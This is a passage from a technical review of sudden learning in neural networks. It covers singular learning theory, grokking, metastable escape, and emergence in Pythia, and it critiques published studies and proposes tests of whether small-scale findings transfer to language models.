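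Researchers can also look beyond the order parameter. Just below the first-order threshold, the copying valley already exists, although it isn't the deepest. A researcher could set a head to copy, train it on slightly fewer than 300 examples and see whether it keeps copying. If it does, the new solution was available before any ordinary run showed it. This test requires knowing the solution in advance.

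### When a more complex solution becomes worthwhile

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes the balance between fit and complexity for a much wider class of models. Like the theory of Lavie and colleagues, it is Bayesian: it asks how probable each setting of the weights is, given the data. Each solution, together with the weight settings around it, has a free energy of approximately

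F = nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, and λ measures complexity. The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable one.

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its λ is 20 higher. B gains 0.01*n* from its better fit and pays 20 ln *n* for its complexity:

| Examples n | Gain from lower loss | Cost of complexity | More probable solution |
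|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 184 | A, overwhelmingly |
| 19,000 | 190 | 197 | A, by about 1,100 to 1 |
| 19,800 | 198 | 198 | About even |
| 20,600 | 206 | 199 | B, by about 1,500 to 1 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 212 | B, overwhelmingly |

The preference reverses within a few per cent of 19,800 examples, although neither solution changes. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can change where the preference reverses. For example, if B had an extra constant penalty of 20, it would reverse at about 22,000 examples.

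The number λ, called the local learning coefficient, describes how quickly the region of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" gets stricter. Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², that region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just w₁², the second weight can take any value, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is ½. A solution with many such free directions has a low λ and counts as simple in this theory, however many weights the network has.

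### Following the coefficient through training

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for an ordinary transformer, so researchers estimate it. They run noisy gradient descent from a checkpoint, with a pull back towards that checkpoint, and multiply the average rise in loss by a known factor. In a simple region, the loss rises little because the noise mostly moves the weights in directions that barely affect it.

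Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, did this throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided the run wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in each stage:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Which token tends to follow which |
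| 900 to 6,500 | Common short phrases and the use of position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads |

A fifth stage showed no significant change. A transformer trained on regression problems also went through five stages, and other seeds gave similar divisions into stages.

Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, this method can be used without knowing the mechanism. But Hoogland and colleagues looked for the changes after drawing the boundaries, and a model learns so much during training that searching many measures may turn up a change in any stage. A stricter test would choose the measures first, then check whether their changes line up better with the real boundaries than with randomly placed ones. Hoogland and colleagues make no causal claim, and their stages come from one size of network, so the stages are not phase transitions in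 the strict sense.

Some results also don't fit the simplest version of the theory. In the example above, learning moves from a simple solution to a more complex one, but the estimate of λ fell while the previous-token heads formed and during two stages of the regression task. A fall in λ can still lower the free energy if the loss doesn't rise, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem. Another difficulty is that λ is defined at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints aren't at one.

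### A favoured solution that training doesn't reach

Bayesian probability measures how strongly the data favour a solution, but gradient descent may not reach the favoured one. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares Bayesian transitions with those during training in a small network that compresses six inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Its solutions arrange the weights as the corners of polygons. The pentagon has a loss of 0.069 and a λ of 7, and the hexagon a loss of 0.048 and a λ of 8.5. The free energy formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When the researchers sampled the Bayesian probabilities directly, the switch came between 600 and 700.

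They then trained networks by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, where the hexagon is the favoured solution. The networks moved from four corners to five, but the researchers never saw one move from five to six. This may be because the five- and six-corner solutions are far apart, or because a barrier of high loss separates them.

Grokking shows the distinction more clearly, because n stays fixed throughout a run. Suppose a memorising and a generalising solution both fit 4,000 training examples perfectly, and the generalising one has a λ that is 20 lower. Its free energy is lower by 20 ln 4,000, or about 166. This difference is the same at step 1,000 and step 100,000, so it can't explain when the network switches. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses λ to rank the solutions and attributes the timing to training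 dynamics. In its experiments on modular addition, the estimated λ tracked the onset of generalisation.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the difference in free energy predicts the delay. Of 500 networks learning addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The delay was related to the difference in the expected direction, but only weakly. In a second test, on the polygon network, even the direction of the relationship depended on the method used to detect a transition. These results are not surprising, because in chemistry, from which Lakkapragada borrowed the idea, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference in free energy between them.

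### Escape from a metastable state

A solution is metastable if it isn't the best one but small changes to the weights only make it worse. Supercooled water is metastable in the same sense: it can stay liquid below 0 °C until something disturbs it. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that a grokking network sits in such a state until random variation between training batches carries it over a barrier. The expected waiting time τ then follows

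ln τ = constant + E/T

where E is the effective height of the barrier and T, the counterpart of temperature, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. If E/T is 5, halving the learning rate raises it to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times as long. Without a barrier, halving the learning rate would only double the wait.

They tested this on three-layer linear networks with two features to learn and a penalty on large weights. Networks with ordinary random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. Networks deliberately started in a state with only one feature took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other, and those started with neither took more than 10,000. The delays ended abruptly, as in grokking. These experiments show that a network placed in such a state can get stuck there for a long time, but not that a network with random starting weights would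 end up in one.

Ersoy and Wiesner also measured the waiting time at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each. The logarithm of the waiting time was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate, with an R² of 0.991. This fit is weaker evidence of a barrier than it appears, because a waiting time simply proportional to one divided by the learning rate, with no barrier, would still give an R² of 0.91 at the same five rates. Multiplying each waiting time by the learning rate before plotting would remove this effect. Every run used a batch size of 64, so the predicted effect of batch size remains untested.

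Their closest match to an ordinary grokking curve raises another problem. The network trained on only 25 examples, and its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs before falling sharply. The stated batch size was 64, so unless the batches repeated examples at random, each one contained the whole training set, and there was no random variation to push the network out of the high-error state. The work on solvable models also showed that a linear network can stay near a saddle point for a long time without noise.

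Grokking does not always require this kind of noise. Chen, Wang and colleagues computed each gradient from the entire training set, and all 30 of their networks still generalised. The networks reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182, even though their starting weights and training examples differed. Random escapes would be much more spread out, because the standard deviation of the waiting time should be about as large as its mean.

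To test whether noise drives the escape from the plateau in a network that groks, a researcher can save one checkpoint on the plateau and continue training from it many times, changing only the order of the data. If noise drives the escape and the average wait is 5,000 epochs, about 18% of the copies should escape within the first 1,000 epochs, and about 14% should still be on the plateau after 10,000. If all the copies generalise at nearly the same time, the network was making steady progress on the plateau rather than relying on a random fluctuation to escape.

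## Checking whether a small-scale finding holds in language models

The clearest explanations of sudden learning come from small networks trained on a single task. The evidence on whether these explanations also apply to jumps in language models varies a lot in strength.

### Four grades of transfer

Suppose small networks learn to copy suddenly because attention is slow to find the right token. A language model could resemble them in four ways, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

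| Grade | What the language model would have to show | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Similar curve | Its copying ability also jumps during training | Many unrelated causes produce such a curve |
| Same internal structure | Heads that attend to the right token form at the time of the jump | The heads may be a by-product |
| Same response to an intervention | Supplying the right attention pattern brings the jump forward, and supplying an unrelated one doesn't | Attention may be only one of several causes |
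| Correct numerical prediction | Doubling the context delays the jump by the factor measured in small networks | The match may be luck, or come from constants fitted afterwards |

A finding can reach a high grade without reaching the lower ones. For example, extra practice data speeds up learning of almost any skill, so two networks may respond to it the same way while using different mechanisms. It therefore helps to grade each part of a claim separately.

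### When abilities appear in Pythia

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks for the same cause in language models and synthetic tasks. The language models are Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. Each test is a single prompt. In the copying test, the model reads a string, then the same string without its last token, and has to supply that token. The other tests are completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary.

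The procedure has five steps:

1. Check whether the final checkpoint gives the right token the highest probability.
2. If it does, find the first checkpoint that does so by binary search, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. This works only if a model that gets the prompt right doesn't later get it wrong, which the researchers checked.
3. Record every head's attention pattern on the prompt at that checkpoint.
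4. Insert these patterns into the preceding checkpoint, one head at a time, and rank the heads by how much the probability of the right token rises. Leave out heads that mostly learn to attend to the first token.
5. Insert the patterns of the top 16 heads together.

All models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned to copy, but some smaller ones never did. Larger models learned sooner on average, though the timing varied between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints, so right-or-wrong scoring did not create the jump. Inserting the 16 patterns recovered most of the jump.

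This is causal evidence that attention matters, but it has limits. The preceding checkpoint is usually only 1,000 steps earlier, so the test shows that the rest of the model was nearly ready just before the jump, not that it had been ready for most of the plateau. Inserting the patterns into much earlier checkpoints would show how long it had been ready. A head's attention pattern also depends on earlier layers, so inserting it may supply the results of other computations that the earlier model lacked. The researchers also ranked the heads on the same prompt they used for the final test, so the result needs checking on new prompts and against 16 random heads.

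Testing single prompts limits the claim further. Different prompts for the same task jumped at different steps, so average accuracy over many prompts could rise gradually. For two copying prompts in the same 410-million-parameter model, the top 16 heads for each prompt had about six in common on average, against about 1.5 expected by chance. The overlap ranged from ten heads in one model to two in another, so not every model clearly reused the same mechanism. In the test with John and Mary, a model could also pass just by favouring the name Mary, which swapping the names would reveal.

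### Sparsity and context length

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so the researchers built two synthetic tasks that each have one. In the *linear map* task, the network reads a row of random bits and outputs another row. Each output bit shows whether its own fixed set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. In the *cellular automata* task, a row of coloured cells changes repeatedly, and each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. The network has to work out from the earlier rows which of 256 possible rules applies.

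On the linear map, a one-layer network learned the output bits in sudden steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two heads narrowed their attention to the right inputs as the loss on one output bit dropped. The researchers then varied the size of the sets of input bits that mattered. With rows of 8 bits, the network could learn sets of any size. With 16 bits, sets containing about half of them were hardest to learn. With 32 bits, the network learned almost nothing in 10,000 training steps unless each set contained one bit or all 32. The number of possible sets may explain this pattern. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose 8, but only one way to choose all 16.

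The automata task has a simple attention pattern at every length, but longer rows still made it harder. Rows of 4 cells gave smooth learning, while rows of up to 256 gave increasingly long plateaus followed by sudden drops. With 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at every length. As a useful control, they also changed the number of rules or colours, which mostly left the plateau's length unchanged. But longer rows also meant fewer separate examples per training step, which could explain some of the delay.

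| Finding | Grade reached in Pythia |
|---|---|
| Predictions jump at times that depend on the seed | Similar curve |
| Previous-token and copying patterns appear at the jump | Same internal structure |
| Supplying attention patterns produces the ability | Same response, in part |
| Longer contexts and medium sparsity lengthen the plateau | Not tested |
| More attention heads speed up learning | Not tested separately from size |

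Pythia's response to supplied attention only partly matches the result from the synthetic tasks. In the synthetic tasks, the bias was present throughout training and sped up learning. In Pythia, the researchers changed a finished checkpoint and measured its output, so the result doesn't show that attention limited the speed of learning.

The last row matters for the researchers' suggestion that larger language models learn sooner partly because they have more heads. Larger Pythia models also tend to have more layers, and extra layers made the linear map harder to learn. Networks with 8 or 12 layers could not solve it in 10,000 steps. Training language models that differ only in their number of heads would test the suggestion. The researchers also leave open whether their findings hold above 410 million parameters or for more advanced abilities.

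### Repeating a data intervention at several sizes

Changes to the training data are easier to repeat across sizes than changes to attention. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) added synthetic text to the training data of four Pythia models (14 to 160 million parameters) while induction heads were forming. This strengthened the heads at every size. Text chosen using the smallest model worked better in the largest model than text chosen using the largest model itself.

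The response to the intervention was the same across an 11-fold range of model sizes, but this may not hold far beyond that range. The copying exercises that Sabry and Belz mixed into ordinary text did not strengthen induction heads at 1 billion parameters. The effect can also depend on which ability is tested. When the sparse-attention researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on artificial sequences before ordinary text, the models learned to complete a repeated word sooner, but did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list sooner. These comparisons are weak evidence because each condition had only four seeds.

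*From Copying to Composition* (2026) shows how a transfer claim can fail. The study continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic documents, selected natural passages, or ordinary text. It required in advance that the natural passages teach the skill at least as early as the synthetic documents. After 1 billion tokens, the model trained on synthetic documents gave exactly the right answer on 99.4% of tests, compared with 1.3% for the other two. Scores on five outside tasks changed by no more than 3 points, but none of these tasks had met the study's own standard for testing transfer. So even when a language model learns a skill from synthetic data, that may not show how it would learn the skill from natural text.

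### How poor tuning can look like a failure of transfer

Before concluding that a small-scale finding doesn't hold in larger models, a researcher should check that the small models were well tuned. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with 4 to 268 million parameters under many configurations, which are combinations of settings such as the learning rate. They fitted a scaling law for pretraining loss to the models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on larger ones:

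| Configurations tried per size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible scaling law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate one |
| 64 | Visible, but forecasts are imprecise |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need more tuning because fewer configurations work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random configurations therefore has a 28% chance of finding at least one within that range for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger.

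This difference can make a real effect seem to reverse with size. Suppose a new component lowers the best possible loss by 0.05 at every size but needs a lower learning rate. If the researcher keeps the old rate, the mismatch might add 0.08 to the small model's loss and 0.02 to the large one's. The component would then seem to raise the small model's loss by 0.03 and lower the large one's by 0.03. Poor tuning could also create a false jump in an ability as size increases, if the ability appears only in well-tuned models and larger models are easier to tune.

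Extensive tuning is practical at small sizes. If the data grows in proportion to the parameters, one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues demonstrated the approach by testing whether a transformer should normalise its values before or after each sublayer. They trained at least 128 configurations per design at each of three sizes. They then checked whether the search had come close to the best loss, whether tuning became easier with size, whether models with equal loss did equally well on tasks, and whether a law fitted to two sizes predicted the third. Normalising before the sublayer gave better results over the tested range and was easier to tune, which agrees with current practice. They already knew that answer, so the method still needs a test on an open question.

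The scaling law reaches the highest grade, a correct numerical prediction, but only for loss and over a limited range. Separate estimates, each based on 128 runs, agreed near the data but diverged when extrapolated far beyond it. The approach also assumes that the training data stays the same, and it can't predict the loss at which an ability will appear.

### Architecture comparisons in synthetic pretraining

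In Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu tested whether synthetic tasks can predict which architectures will work best on natural text. Five tasks measured different skills:

- following a chain of links between items, without writing down the steps;
- finding everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly;
- storing facts from invented biographies;
- combining memorised arithmetic facts;
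- generating sentences from a complicated grammar.

The networks had fewer than 100 million parameters. To reduce the role of luck, Allen-Zhu varied their size and the task's difficulty, and used the best of several learning rates.

The main product was the *Canon layer*, which mixes each token's representation *h* with those of the three tokens before it:

new h_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3)

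The weights are learned separately for each number in the representation. This gives a token information about its predecessor without using an attention head, as the smeared keys of Olsson and colleagues do. On the synthetic tasks, it let transformers follow chains two to four times as long.

Allen-Zhu then compared the architectures on natural text, first with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. In Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens. The comparison included three linear models (gated linear attention, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2), which compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size:

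| Prediction from synthetic tasks | 100 billion tokens | 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve standard transformers | Hidden by differences between seeds | Confirmed, by 0.8 to 1.5 points on average |
| With Canon layers, gated linear attention matches Gated DeltaNet | Consistent, but noisy | Confirmed, within 0.3 points on average |
| Linear models retrieve information less reliably than transformers | Confirmed | Confirmed |
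| Canon layers never make a linear model worse | Too noisy to tell | Failed for the smallest Mamba2, which lost about 2 points on MMLU |
| Transformers can follow longer chains than linear models | All models near guessing | Nearly all models still near guessing |

The first row shows why a null result doesn't necessarily refute a finding. If benchmark scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 1-point gain 80% of the time takes about 35 runs per design. A handful of runs would usually miss a real gain of that size. The larger study had both more tokens and better data, so we don't know which made the gain visible.

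The test on natural text also has to measure the right skill. With 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt, all the models found a conspicuous "magic number" with almost perfect accuracy. When they had to recall a birth year from an ordinary sentence, transformers scored at least 99.5%, but linear models scored between 72% and 98%.

The architectures mostly responded to Canon layers in the predicted direction. Chains two to four times as long do not translate into a particular benchmark gain, so the size of the response did not carry over. The prediction about chains remains largely untested, because only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than guessing (about 50% compared with 33%) when asked for the birth year of someone "born in the same year as" a person whose year the prompt had given. Most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of other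 text. Allen-Zhu designed the layers, the tasks and both comparisons, so an independent replication would be valuable.

### Does grokking happen in pretraining?

Grokking is harder to transfer because pretraining lacks several of the conditions under which researchers have studied it:

| | Modular arithmetic | Language-model pretraining | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | Hundreds to many thousands | About one | With fresh data, the training loss is already a test on unseen text |
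| Weight decay | Often strong (1 in the main run by Nanda and colleagues) | Usually weaker (0.1 is common) | It may remove memorised answers more slowly |
| Data size | Often a few thousand equations | Billions to trillions of tokens | In small networks, more data shrinks the delay |
| Tasks | One rule | Many skills and facts at once | Different skills may generalise at different times |

Barez and colleagues conclude that nobody has shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining. Even in modular arithmetic, delayed generalisation occurs less reliably as the modulus, and therefore the dataset, grows. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found no network size that generalised late in all ten seeds when the modulus was 193, 197 or 199.

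The main claim of grokking in a large language model comes from *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* by Li, Fan and Zhou (2025). They examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model. They counted a training text as memorised once its loss became low and stayed near its final value, and a test question as learned once the model consistently answered it correctly. They then paired groups of texts with similar groups of questions and found that scores on the questions rose after the loss on the texts had levelled off. This happened at different times for different groups, which they call local grokking.

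The definition of memorisation is a problem because the model makes only roughly one pass over the data, so a text's loss can become low before the model has trained on it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that the model combines what it learned from other texts, but that is already a form of generalisation. Comparing the loss on training texts with the loss on unseen texts from the same source would show whether there was a memorisation phase.

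Grouping questions by when the model began to answer them consistently correctly can also produce a jump from noise alone. Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions at random at each of ten checkpoints. It will get about 310 of them wrong at the sixth checkpoint and right at all four after it. The average score for this group will be about 50% over the first five checkpoints, 0% at the sixth and 100% from the seventh, although the model has learned nothing. Using some checkpoints to choose the groups and measuring the jump on others, or on similar new questions, would avoid this.

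Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* that some of the pattern may come from fine-tuning, since Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. Muckatira and colleagues instead tested their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences without fine-tuning. They treated a pair as a training example if a key phrase from it, such as "this sketch", appeared word for word in the training text, and as a test example otherwise.

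For five kinds of grammar, accuracy usually took 100 to 900 steps longer to reach 80% on the test examples than on the training examples. Random splits of the same sizes rarely gave such long delays. The five came from 67 candidates, most of which were excluded because they were too easy, too hard or unsuitable for the method. A sixth passed these filters but showed no delay, so five out of six is a fair summary of the result.

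The delay may reflect word frequency rather than memorisation. Phrases that occur in the training text tend to contain common words, which a model learns sooner, and the random splits don't control for this. The researchers also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared at any point in the 2,000 steps, so the model had not yet been trained on some "training" phrases when its accuracy rose. Removing a random half of the phrases from the training text would separate the effect of seeing a phrase from the effect of word frequency.

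Both studies show, at most, a curve similar to the one in small-scale experiments. A stronger test would mix a small set of modular-addition equations into ordinary pretraining text, repeat them a controlled number of times and hold out the rest. If the small-scale explanations apply, accuracy on the held-out equations should lag behind accuracy on the repeated ones, and the lag should shrink when the model trains on more distinct equations.

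### A checklist for transfer claims

1. Name the grade of transfer, and the sizes and abilities the claim covers.
2. Derive the prediction from small networks and fix any constants before training the language model.
3. Tune every size and design separately, and report how many configurations each received.
4. Change only the suspected cause, and include a similar change that should have no effect.
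5. Use several seeds and many prompts, and don't test on the prompts used to choose heads or skills.
6. Show that the experiment could have detected the predicted effect. If every model is guessing, the result says nothing about transfer.
7. State which result would refute the claim and which would be inconclusive.

For example, Zucchet and colleagues found that doubling the sequence length made the plateau in their regression task 1.5 times as long with Adam. A testable claim about language models might be:

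> In 160-million-parameter transformers trained with Adam on one corpus, doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens multiplies the number of training steps needed to exceed 50% accuracy on 500 copying prompts by 1.3 to 1.7. This factor is the ratio of the median step counts over ten seeds per context length, with the learning rate tuned for each length. The claim holds whether the two settings have the same number of tokens per step or the same number of sequences per step. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio that lies entirely outside that range would refute the claim, and one that includes both 1 and 1.5 would be inconclusive.

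A ratio clearly close to 1 would support the suggestion by Muşat and colleagues that the context that matters is shorter in natural text.
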